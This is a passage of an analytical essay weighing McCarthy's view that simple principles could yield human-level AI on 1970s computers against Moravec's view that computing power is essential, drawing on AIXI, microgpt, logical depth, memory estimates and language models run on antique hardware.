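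His case against robots is nevertheless the weakest part of the essay. He writes that physical work makes up the largest sector of the economy, but dismisses most of the physical tasks that factories haven't automated as not worth automating. His examples are stitching sleeves to T-shirts, folding laundry and unloading a dishwasher, which takes him two minutes. These might show that few people would pay for a robot to do such tasks, but not that building one is impossible.

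## Could the principles of intelligence be few and short?

Researchers could still discover a better program even if chips stopped improving. McCarthy thought it would look so obvious afterwards that textbook authors would find the delay the hardest thing to explain. In the same talk, he blamed the delay on people's poor ability to observe their own mental processes. Students now take only a few weeks to learn the rules for "and", "or" and "not", along with predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some". Yet Leibniz missed the rules that Boole later found, and Boole missed predicate calculus, which Gottlob Frege published in 1879.

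The history of logic shows that a simple idea can stay hidden for centuries, but not that the ideas missing from AI are simple. McCarthy took his example from the part of thinking that people had already managed to write down.

Clark (2022), in *The code for AGI will be simple*, quotes John Carmack, the lead programmer of the game *Doom*, as expecting the program to take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions". Carmack said one person could write that much, but nobody could write a new web browser or operating system alone. He has since said that about half a dozen insights are still missing, and he has looked for some of them in research from the 1970s to the 1990s. He thinks many methods from that research failed only because people ran them on one-megahertz computers. If so, the ideas were simple and Moravec was right about why they didn't work.

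Carmack's numbers are an experienced programmer's judgement, and he doesn't derive them from anything. Telmo Menezes partly agreed with him in a reply to Clark, but pointed out that a few lines of modern Python rely on decades of other people's software.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the obstacle to general intelligence in machines is philosophical. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argues that a universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain, so a program for general intelligence must exist. He thinks nobody can write it because nobody can explain how people come up with new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that minds form theories by guessing and then criticising their guesses, rather than by extracting them from repeated observations. He finds it plausible that a single idea is missing, though it would have to be one of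 the best anyone has ever had.

Deutsch's claim is hard to test. He argues that nobody can specify in advance what a creative program should output, so good performance on a list of tasks wouldn't convince him that a machine had the missing ability. He bases his view that the missing idea might be a single one on the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees.

### How much design fits in a genome?

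The human genome holds about 700 megabytes, and whatever people are born knowing has to fit in it along with the instructions for everything else in the body. If there are 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, as Cannell counts, the genome has one bit for every 36,000 of them. Alexei Koulakov of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory estimates that the wiring of the cortex could hold about 280 terabytes, 400,000 times as much as the genome. He and his colleagues have written an algorithm that puts artificial networks through a similar "genomic bottleneck". It compresses them more than earlier methods did, but Koulakov says no technology can yet compress a network by a factor of 400,000.

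So the genome can only give rules for growing the brain's connections and changing them with experience, not list the connections themselves. This is a good argument against a large innate store of facts, and it suggests that much of what an adult brain contains is learned.

The genome's size is a weaker argument that the rules are simple. At 40 characters a line, 700 megabytes is about 17 million lines of code. Carmack's program, at 30,000 lines, would be nearly 600 times smaller. Some of the genome concerns other parts of the body, such as the liver, and much of it may do nothing, but judging by size alone, it could hold a program as complicated as an operating system.

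Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes gives a tighter limit. A commenter on *neuroscience basics for lesswrongians* reports the argument that human intelligence must be simple because evolution has had time for only a few complex adaptations since the two lineages separated. Geneticists have counted about 35 million single-letter differences between the genomes. At 2 bits each, that is under 9 megabytes, or some 220,000 lines of code, although inserted and deleted stretches of DNA add more. Most of these differences probably have no effect.

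But this only limits how much someone would have to add to a chimpanzee's brain, and nobody can build one of those either. The difference could also be mostly size. A mutation that lets young nerve cells divide a few more times takes very little DNA and produces a much bigger brain. That would be a small change to the program and a large increase in hardware, which is closer to Moravec's view than to McCarthy's.

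### Is there one algorithm in the cortex?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues from anatomy that the human brain contains a fairly simple core of intelligence. The cortex consists of something like 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. He thinks these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm and start out with random connections. People used this one design to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, and evolution can't have prepared it for any of them in particular. Byrnes expects someone to discover this core and build machines that replace today's language models, perhaps on modest hardware.

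*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the idea of a single learning algorithm to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed how alike the different parts of the cortex are. The rival theory is that the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms that learning mostly tunes. Some of the best evidence against this theory comes from an experiment around 2000, in which Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. It developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, and the animals could use it to see. The resulting maps were less orderly than those in a normal visual cortex, so the areas aren't completely interchangeable.

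Byrnes concedes that nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what its six layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. So he is confident that the cortex's algorithm is simple without knowing what it is. The theory of the cortex may look short partly because nobody has had to write down the details.

The brain also has structures beneath the cortex. One of Byrnes's readers thought that the cortex does roughly what a language model does, which is build a huge predictive model of the world, and that machines mainly lack the structures underneath. If so, researchers could add the missing parts to existing models. In 2016, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that evolution gave the brain many "cost functions", measures of error that learning tries to reduce, which vary between brain areas and change as a child grows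 up. A short learning rule could then depend on a long innate list of things to learn. The list must still fit in the genome, but it could take up far more room than the rule.

### An ideal agent in one equation

One definition of intelligence is certainly short. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that would do as well as possible in any environment a computer can simulate, given no prior knowledge of which one it is in. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, treats this "Universal AI" as the theoretical end point of machine intelligence.

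AIXI interacts with its environment in turns. On turn i it takes an action aᵢ and receives eᵢ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rᵢ. On turn k, with a lifetime of m turns, it chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each max and Σ say what it ranges over. The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

- q is a program that might be generating the environment. The last sum covers every q that, run on a universal computer U with the actions a₁ to aₘ as input, outputs exactly e₁ to eₘ.
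- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves its weight, so AIXI prefers simple explanations of what it has seen.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ over e averages over what the environment might do next, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best action.
- "arg max" picks the action that starts the best plan.

For example, suppose pressing a lever has produced a reward five times in a row, and only two programs fit this history. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the lever always produces a reward; in the second, which is 13 bits long, the rewards stop after the fifth press. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, a ratio of 8 to 1, so AIXI assigns a probability of 8/9 to a reward on the next press.

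No computer can calculate this. Finding the weights requires knowing which programs output AIXI's history, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A machine may therefore wait forever for a program's output unless it sets a time limit, which could make it discard the one correct explanation just before that program produces its output.

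Hutter also described a version of AIXI that ignores programs longer than l bits and stops each one after t steps. A computer can run it, but each decision takes about t × 2^l steps. At 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. So AIXI shows that the principles of an ideal mind can be extremely short if computing power is unlimited, but it doesn't show how short they are for a mind that has limited time to answer.

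The equation also doesn't specify U. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice can make AIXI behave very badly, because U affects which explanations count as short. A designer who picks a sensible U has already given the agent some knowledge.

### A language model in 200 lines

*microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a 200-line program that trains and runs a GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT. It uses only Python and its standard library.

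It learns from a list of 32,033 first names. Its 27 symbols are the 26 letters and a marker for where a name begins and ends. The network has 4,192 parameters, which start out random. To guess the next letter, it compares the current letter with all the earlier ones and takes a weighted mixture of information from them, a step called attention. It then passes the result through a small two-layer network to get a probability for each of the 27 symbols.

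The program then measures its error as −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the letter that actually came next. Random guessing gives −ln(1/27), or about 3.3. The program uses backpropagation to nudge every parameter to reduce the error. After 1,000 names and about a minute on a laptop, the error is about 2.37, which is like guessing among 11 equally likely letters instead of 27. The program can now invent names such as "karai" and "vialan".

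"This file is the complete algorithm," Karpathy writes in the code. "Everything else is just efficiency." He lists what a commercial model adds, including trillions of tokens of text, hundreds of billions of parameters and thousands of processors running for months, and says none of it alters the core algorithm.

That is a lot of efficiency. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, and microgpt makes about 7,000 predictions:

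6 × 4,192 × 7,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁸ operations

A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens takes

6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

nearly 10¹⁷ times as many. At microgpt's speed, Karpathy's laptop would need about 130 billion years. Better software helps, since Carmack says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack* that loops in Python can be thousands to perhaps a million times slower than the same work on a graphics processor. But even a million-fold improvement would leave 130,000 years.

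The 200 lines are just as useless without data. Microgpt, trained on names, can only produce names, and a larger version would need training text about chemistry before it could produce text about chemistry. Turning a large model into a chatbot also takes sample conversations and a way to score its answers. Karpathy correctly says the algorithm hardly changes at this stage, but the data adds a good deal of human judgement.

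Microgpt is good evidence that a powerful *learning method* can be short. It is also a fair match for McCarthy's textbook, because Karpathy says he spent a decade simplifying to reach it. It does not show whether a scaled-up GPT would amount to human-level AI, and Byrnes and Deutsch both think such a system lacks something essential.

### Short programs that must run for a long time

Description length, the size of the shortest program that produces something, measures what McCarthy's textbook would have to contain. It doesn't include running time. In *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), Charles Bennett, who had earlier worked out how to compute without erasing, proposed a second measure to cover that. In its simplest form, the logical depth of a string x is

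the least running time of any program p that prints x and has ℓ(p) ≤ K(x) + s,

where K(x) is the description length of x and s is a small allowance for programs slightly longer than the shortest.

Mathematicians can construct a string that is certain to be deep. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven programs shorter than three bits (one empty, two with one bit and four with two bits). If each program runs for a fixed number of steps, at least one of the eight strings will not be printed. In the same way, a procedure can run every program shorter than 10,000 bits for a trillion steps each, then print the first 10,000-bit string that none of them printed.

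Those instructions can fit in a few thousand bits, so the surviving string has a short description. But by construction, no program shorter than 10,000 bits can print it within a trillion steps, so anyone who wants the string quickly has to store nearly all of it.

| String of 10,000 bits | Length of the shortest program | Running time of a near-shortest program |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Very short | Long enough to print it |
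| Results of coin flips | About 10,000 bits | Long enough to print it |
| The first string left over | A few thousand bits at most | More than a trillion steps |

One of McCarthy's two claims could be true without the other. Simple principles can be described briefly, but a program based on them might still be too slow for the computers of 1976. A textbook could contain everything there is to know about building a mind, and the program it describes could still need a very large computer. Moravec would then be right about the need for computing power, even though McCarthy was right that the principles are simple.

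Large language models appear to be logically deep. Given the training text, a short program can reproduce a model's hundreds of billions of parameters, but it takes around 10²⁵ operations. Nobody has proved that a shorter calculation is impossible, and there is no general method for finding a string's logical depth. McCarthy's rule that heavy computation is a sign of poor understanding in effect assumes that a shorter calculation exists.

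Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one. If human-level intelligence is deep, producing it requires either doing the long computation or copying from a source that already contains the results. Human writing may be such a source, and 10²⁵ operations might be far too few without it.

### Intelligence as accumulated content

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people looking for the principles are mostly looking in the wrong place. He debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected that a few deep insights could let one AI improve itself very rapidly. He pointed to the enormous effect of the small changes that separate human from chimpanzee brains.

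Hanson drew on the experience of Douglas Lenat to argue that researchers overrate clever designs and underrate content. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, but it eventually ran out of useful changes to make. Lenat concluded that programs learn slowly because they contain so little knowledge. He started Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand in the hope that the program would one day have enough knowledge to read on its own. In a later essay, Hanson compared "intelligence" to "betterness". Cities, shoes and songs can all get better, but nobody expects to discover a general theory of betterness that would suddenly improve everything.

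A contribution to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog similarly argues that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so there will be no "wonder algorithm", only better and better gadgets. AIXI is a counterexample in principle, since one equation covers every environment a computer can simulate, but it needs infinite computing. A machine with limited time has to guess which possibilities to try first, and specialised knowledge helps it guess. The blog's claim could therefore still be right about every agent anyone can build.

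Language models provide some evidence for both sides. Hanson was right that a capable machine has to know an enormous amount. Cyc's hand-written facts weren't enough, though, and a short general program that predicts text learned far more of this knowledge than any team could type in. That knowledge still came from people, and nobody knows how much of it such a program could have worked out alone. The engineering also looks more like an accumulation of improvements than a few principles. Genewein and colleagues report that most gains in algorithmic efficiency come from many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design that GPTs use. A method could have a short core and still need hundreds of refinements before anyone can afford to run it.

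Commenters on Byrnes's post raised the same problem about people. One wrote that a brain is practically useless without 5 to 15 years of training by adults, and that they had never heard of a brilliant person who grew up without human contact. Byrnes answered that motivated people with a library teach themselves mathematics or programming to expert level. His best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children with no exposure to a grammatical language created among themselves. This shows that children can produce structure nobody gave them, but they did it as a community, and younger children made the language richer as they joined, so it also shows content accumulating.

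### Who reads the genome?

Critics of the genome argument object that a genome is useless without a cell, a womb and a world to learn from, and that these contain information too. Every claim about short programs has the same problem. Microgpt, for example, needs a Python interpreter, which is a far longer program.

Description length always depends on the machine that reads the program. A standard theorem limits how much it depends:

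K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Here U and V are two universal computers, and c, which is the same for every x, is the length of a program that makes U imitate V. The constant hardly matters for a string of a trillion bits, but it could matter more than anything else for a claim that intelligence takes 30,000 lines of code. In an extreme case, an engineer could build a computer that runs a complete human mind whenever someone types a 1, so the program for that mind would be one bit long.

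The cell probably adds little information specific to intelligence, since yeast and human liver cells have similar machinery for reading DNA. A machine doesn't need a cell membrane anyway. A more serious gap in the argument is that it leaves out the environment. The 700 megabytes measure only what a baby inherits, and parents, languages and schools supply a great deal that isn't in anyone's DNA.

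### What would tell the views apart?

The success of large language models doesn't settle the question, because they combine short code with a huge amount of content. A more useful experiment would restrict the content. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by age 13. If a program of Carmack's size learned from that much text, plus some video, to reason as well as a teenager, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's view. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the content could be insufficient or an idea could still be missing.

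Researchers could also remove all chemistry from a model's training text, then give the model a few chemistry textbooks and see whether it learns as quickly as a good student. If intelligence rests on a few simple principles, a better learning method should help with chemistry, law and plumbing at about the same time, whereas if it is a collection of separate skills, progress in one subject should do little for the others. This test is imperfect because a model that has read physics already knows some chemistry.

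If someone builds a human-level machine, engineers can test whether its principles are few by deleting its special-purpose components one at a time and retraining it after each deletion. The principles were few if a small core can learn everything again. But if every deletion lowers performance a little and retraining never restores it, people like Hanson were right that intelligence needs many specialized tools.

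Neuroscientists might get an answer sooner. Adam Marblestone told the Dwarkesh Podcast that how the brain learns might be the "quadrillion-dollar question", and he wants better neuroscience tools to answer it. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, a start-up called Flourish has $500 million to look for a core algorithm in the brain and to build AI that runs on a tiny fraction of today's computing. If its researchers find one, others can check how short it is and run it. If they find a different mechanism in every part they examine, Byrnes's existence proof for a compact learner will still hold, since people are born with one, but the principles will fill a much longer textbook than McCarthy expected.

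## Would older or smaller computers be enough with the right program?

McCarthy's claim about the computers of 1976 is easier to check than his claim about simple principles, because the computers' specifications are known. According to Moravec's figures, the KA-10 at Stanford ran about a million instructions a second and had 9.4 million bits of main memory, or 1.2 megabytes. The newer KL-10 was about five times as fast, according to the timings in McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec*.

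### A billion parameters on a PDP-10

A language model with a billion parameters is small by today's standards. It does about two operations per parameter for each token, so if the KA-10 managed one operation per instruction, a token would take

2 × 10⁹ operations ÷ 10⁶ per second = 2,000 seconds,

or 33 minutes. An English word averages about one and a third tokens. One word would therefore take roughly 45 minutes, and an answer of 100 words would take three days. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would need nearly eight months.

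The real machine would have been slower, because one operation usually takes several instructions. Yeo (2025) ran a model with 260,000 parameters on a 486, a common PC chip of the early 1990s, and got 2.08 tokens a second. At the same two operations per parameter, that is only about a million operations a second on a chip that runs at 66 million cycles a second.

The parameters wouldn't fit in the KA-10's memory either. At 8 bits each they take 8 billion bits, 850 times what the memory could hold, so the computer would have to read them from disk again for every token. Moravec gives the disk channel's speed as 6.4 million bits a second, so each reading would take 21 minutes. On the KL-10 the arithmetic would take under seven minutes, but the reading would still take 21 if the disks were no faster. Programmers in 1976 would have had the same problem that Dettmers describes in modern chips.

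Engineers know some ways to reduce the data and arithmetic a language model needs. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes BitNet, a design in which every parameter is −1, 0 or 1, so the processor only has to add and subtract. Each parameter takes about 1.58 bits, so the disk could deliver a billion of them in four minutes.

None of this gives a minimum for intelligence. The three-day figure is for a method that uses every parameter for every token, and a better program might use very few at a time. The estimate could also be too low, since a model with a billion parameters can't do most of the intellectual work people do.

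### How many bits does a person know?

Even a clever program has to store what it knows, so memory comes closer to a true lower bound on what a computer needs. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not Rolf Landauer, the physicist behind the Landauer limit) used several methods to estimate how much people remember. His estimates, published in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), were about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

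Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the main method, in which Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information got through. In the experiments he analysed, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took tests, often multiple-choice ones on which even a vague memory helps. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material corrected for lucky or intelligent guesses. People retained close to two bits per second of exposure, whatever the material. Over a lifetime this adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits.

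The KA-10's main memory could hold less than 1% of that, but a big disk drive of the mid-1970s held around 200 megabytes, enough by Landauer's estimate for everything a person knows. Merkle's conclusion was close to McCarthy's. He thought people could build a device with human skills using little more hardware than they had in 1988, if they knew how to organise it.

Others get much larger numbers. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, guessed that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of information found in a language model, which he thought would compress to 10¹⁰ bits. That gives 10¹¹ bits for the whole cortex, or roughly 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes put the text of those books at about 3 gigabytes after compression, which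 Peek would have needed 380 years to learn at two bits a second.

The table compares these estimates with the computer of 1976.

| What the computer has to store | Bits | Multiple of the KA-10's main memory | Time to read it once from disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's estimate | 10⁹ | 106 | 2.6 minutes |
| A billion 8-bit parameters | 8 × 10⁹ | 850 | 21 minutes |
| Byrnes's limit, 2023 | 10¹¹ | 11,000 | 4.3 hours |
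| Byrnes's limit, 2024 | 10¹² | 110,000 | 43 hours |
| One byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 85 million | 4 years |

A program may not have to read all its stored knowledge at every step. Byrnes points out that people often fail to connect a painting with an old drawing until a friend gives them a hint. If the brain searched its whole memory for every thought, nobody would need the hint. So most of what a person knows is probably unused at any moment, and a program with a well-organised disk could fetch only the relevant part.

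The bound from memory assumes that a human-level machine must store as much knowledge as a person has, although a machine that could look things up might manage with less. The bound could also be too low. Merkle notes that Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle, or the size of working memory. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than the facts require. If he was right, a machine with room for only 10⁹ bits might store everything a person knows and still be bad at using it.

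### What the eyes and ears deliver

Moravec's strongest reason for doubting the old machines was that they seemed too slow and too small for perception. He estimated that an eye supplies ten million pixels every second, so a KA-10 could spend only a tenth of an instruction on each. Even at one bit per pixel, the stream would exceed the disk channel's capacity and fill the main memory in less than a second. In 2004, Moravec recalled that the PDP-10 had been "hugely insufficient" for simple real-time stereo vision.

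Doing anything useful with a pixel takes far more than one instruction. Subtracting a local average, one of the simple operations in Moravec's comparison, took the KA-10 about 150 instructions per pixel. To apply that operation to everything an eye delivers, a computer would need to execute 1.5 billion instructions a second, as many as 1,500 KA-10s could execute together.

This is a lower bound for a machine that has to examine every pixel at human speed, since no program can respond to a pixel it hasn't read. But a program could ignore most of the picture. Moravec had allowed a factor of 16 for this, and McCarthy demanded more. A program that looked only at a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, ten times a second, would have ten instructions for each pixel, still 15 times too few for the local average.

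Hearing is much easier. Telephone-quality sound has 8,000 samples a second, which leaves the KA-10 about 125 instructions for each. Reading is easier still. At a reading speed of 300 words a minute, or five a second, the KA-10 could run 200,000 instructions for each word. A model with a billion parameters uses more than 13,000 times as many. So if McCarthy was right about conversation at human speed, there must be a program that can understand a word in 200,000 instructions. Nobody has written such a program or proved that it can't exist.

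The argument from perception therefore rules out the KA-10 as the brain of a robot with human eyesight, but it doesn't rule out a slow machine that works through text. McCarthy was right to say "perhaps" about vision, although Moravec would say that good reasoning depends on the same computationally demanding machinery as seeing.

### Guesses at the smallest sufficient machine

Yudkowsky has made the boldest estimates. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably fit a mind as capable and fast as a human's onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with poorer control of its movements. He suggested that human programmers might eventually get such a mind to run on something like a home computer from 1995 before they ran out of improvements. He didn't know whether getting close to that limit would take them a hundred years or a thousand.

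A 286 ran one or two million instructions a second, so Yudkowsky's first claim is nearly the same as McCarthy's. Byrnes knew of no written argument for it and found two objections plausible. One is the problem with pixels, which a critic had raised against real-time vision on a 286. The other is that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, about an eighth of Landauer's estimate, and is probably too slow to work out again whatever knowledge it can't store. A home computer of 1995 had a hard disk that could hold several times 10⁹ bits and a processor dozens of times faster than a 286, but it still couldn't have kept up with a human eye.

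Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a January 2023 gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU (8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) is enough to run a mind at human speed with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate assumes that researchers have had about three years to make such a program efficient after learning how to write it.

Byrnes starts from the lower end of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, at most 10¹⁴ signals through synapses each second and about one FLOP for each. He then argues that a program doesn't have to imitate neurons. He gives the example of a programmer who needed a 3-gigahertz PC to reproduce exactly a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Looser imitations had played the same games well on 25-megahertz machines. He thinks a sensible program would cut the computation by a factor of about 100 in this way, though he admits he doesn't justify the number.

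Cannell objected in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a GPU reaches its advertised speed only when multiplying large, dense matrices, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. If a GPU has to fetch one byte for each operation, 10¹⁴ operations a second require 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch only 10¹² bytes a second from its memory, so a brain-sized model would need a hundred RTX 4090s. Cannell agreed that the brain's knowledge might compress into much less space, but he argued that compressed knowledge takes more computing to use. Another commenter, who works on chips for running models, estimated 68 terabytes at one byte per connection, which he thought would take 960 data-centre GPUs and perhaps $50 million.

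Byrnes replied by comparing the brain with GPT-3. A forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. If the language areas of the cortex account for a tenth of his figure for the brain, they would do ten times as many FLOPs in the third of a second a thought takes. So the brain's large storage doesn't seem to save it any computing. This assumes that one pass through GPT-3 is roughly equivalent to one thought, a comparison Byrnes himself calls vague.

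Their real disagreement is about whether a future program will have to copy the brain's layout, and nobody can settle that before someone writes one. Byrnes's later correction weakens his case. His original 10 gigabytes would fit in the 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, and the processor could read it all a hundred times a second, but a hundred gigabytes would not fit. He still stands by his headline numbers, and says his biggest doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with scale.

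Even if Byrnes is right, his estimate doesn't show that McCarthy was. An RTX 4090 does about 80 million times as many operations a second as the KA-10. If a mind needed 10¹⁴ operations for each second of thought, the KA-10 would take more than three years to produce that second of thought. But Byrnes estimates only that 10¹⁴ would be enough, and the minimum could be far smaller.

Carmack argues that a year of the experience a mind learns from would fit on a thumb drive. A one-terabyte drive holds about 380,000 bits for every waking second of a year, enough for low-quality video with sound. If a program could learn from such a recording what a small child learns in a year, it wouldn't need anything like the text collections that AI companies use for training. But the size of a recording doesn't determine how much computing it takes to learn from it. In 2025 his company, Keen Technologies,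 showed a robot that learned to play Atari games in real time, using a camera to watch the screen and moving a real joystick. The learning program ran on a gaming laptop. That is a respectable result for one laptop, though a child learns much more in a year than how to play Atari games.

### Language models on antique computers

Hobbyists have tested what old machines can do with modern methods. EXO Labs bought a Windows 98 computer with 128 megabytes of memory for £118.88 and adapted a 700-line program by Karpathy to run on it. The computer had a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*. The next table compares EXO Labs' results with Yeo's, with speeds in tokens per second.

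| Computer | 260,000 parameters | 15 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz | 2.08 | – | – |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz (1996) | 15.3 | 0.43 | – |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 39.3 | 1.03 | 0.0093 (estimate) |

The two smaller models write simple children's stories. The largest, Llama 3.2 1B, can answer general questions, but it doesn't fit in the Pentium's memory. EXO Labs estimated its speed at 0.0093 tokens a second by running one part of the model and testing the disk. At that speed, a 100-word answer would take about four hours.

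The Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, has 64 kilobytes of memory and a 1-megahertz processor. Hackaday's *LLM Ported To The C64, Kinda* (2025) describes a version of the 260,000-parameter story model that runs on it with an extra 2 megabytes of memory. AIToolly's *Soul Player C64* (2026) reports a model with about 25,000 parameters that runs on an unmodified machine and takes around 60 seconds per token. The project's description warns that the model will produce broken sentences. One commenter in the forum thread *Soul Player C64*, started by adunk (2026), doubted for that reason that the design works at all at this scale.

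The code takes up very little space. The programmer rdmsr's *sectorllm* fits all the code needed to run the story model into 1,356 bytes. The model's parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about 190 times as much space.

So the KA-10 could have run the story model. Its 260,000 parameters would have filled less than a quarter of the main memory, and at one operation per instruction it would have produced about two tokens a second. Researchers in 1976 would have been astonished to see a computer make up stories at that speed. But this gives McCarthy's claim little support, because a machine that writes stories for small children is very far from human level. More capable models are too slow to use on these machines.

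### Small models that learned from large ones

Small models have improved a great deal without any change in the old hardware. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and scored 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Meta reports 49% for Llama 3.2 1B, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters. By 2026, Luo and colleagues could assign real software repairs to a coding agent running on Qwen3.8-27B, which is less than a sixth the size of GPT-3. GPT-3 could not have done that work. The KA-10 would take 15 hours per token to run Qwen3.8-27B.

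This is good evidence that early models used their parameters inefficiently, so the size of today's models doesn't show how large a model must be for intelligence. It is weaker evidence that small computers could have produced the small models. In distillation, engineers train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B partly by cutting down a model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on the predictions of that model and of one with 70 billion. Even the story models depend on larger ones, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories they learned from.

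Byrnes suggests a reason why training a big model and then compressing it works better than training a small one. During training, a model has to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, almost all of them false, in case evidence for one gradually builds up. Engineers can remove the failed explanations once training ends, so on this account a mind needs more capacity while learning than afterwards.

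Training a model also takes far more computing than running it. At six operations per parameter for each token, training the 260,000-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about five years on the KA-10. Training a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would have taken the same machine 190 million years. Stanford could have received either model on tape if it had already existed, but could not have trained the larger one.

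McCarthy could reply that he never proposed to train anything, because he expected people to understand intelligence well enough to write the program themselves. Distillation can't refute that, since it only shows how people found the small models they have. But no one has written by hand a program that contains the knowledge in even Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers also didn't have much more computing power to experiment with in the years after 1976. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, estimates that a typical AI program had about a million instructions per second available until around 1990.

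### If the hardware is already there

If existing computers are enough and only the program is missing, the world has a hardware overhang. Whoever found the program could run it at once on every suitable machine. If McCarthy was right, the overhang has existed for at least fifty years.

Byrnes believes a gaming PC is enough for human-level AI, and people had already bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s when he wrote. If he is right, it was already too late for the argument that developing human-level AI sooner would be safer because less computing power would be available to it. He cites Sam Altman as saying something like this in 2023. Byrnes also doubts that the first human-level programs will be so inefficient that they barely run on the largest computers, because far more people experiment on small machines than on large ones, and a start-up or a university group could be the first to find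 a much better method.

An overhang can also appear when finding the program takes enormous machines, because the machines that trained a model can run copies of it afterwards. If each mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, Nvidia's 100-megawatt Rubin site could run about 700,000 copies at its peak 8-bit speed. If engineers then distil the model into a smaller one, much smaller computers can run it too. Byrnes expects the parameters of any such model to reach the dark web sooner or later.

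Anyone who wants to prevent dangerously capable AI by restricting hardware has to decide which computers are too powerful. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* calls a single Commodore 64 almost certainly safe and assumes that any of the world's ten fastest supercomputers could almost certainly run such an AI. By Byrnes's estimate, good gaming PCs would also be too powerful, and by Yudkowsky's, so would the home computers of 1995.

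## Has progress come from more computing or from better ideas?

Nobody yet knows how small a computer could run a mind, but we have a long record of what has improved AI. If Moravec was right in 1976, machines should have improved when researchers got faster computers, but if McCarthy was right, the gains should have come from good ideas, whatever computer they ran on. The answer matters to forecasters because computing power has grown fairly steadily, while nobody can predict when a discovery will come.

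### Thirty years at the same speed

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, treats the history of AI as a test of whether progress depends on computing power. He describes how AI researchers missed out on decades of progress in hardware because the price of the machines they could afford fell as fast as the cost of computing. That price dropped from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the end of that decade, and each time it bought about one MIPS (a million instructions per second). After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. By then programs could read text and recognise speech, and cars could steer themselves across the country.

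Computer companies lent chess programmers supercomputers for the publicity, and chess programs improved throughout the decades when the rest of AI was stuck. Moravec credits a few good ideas and a library of known openings and endings, but especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

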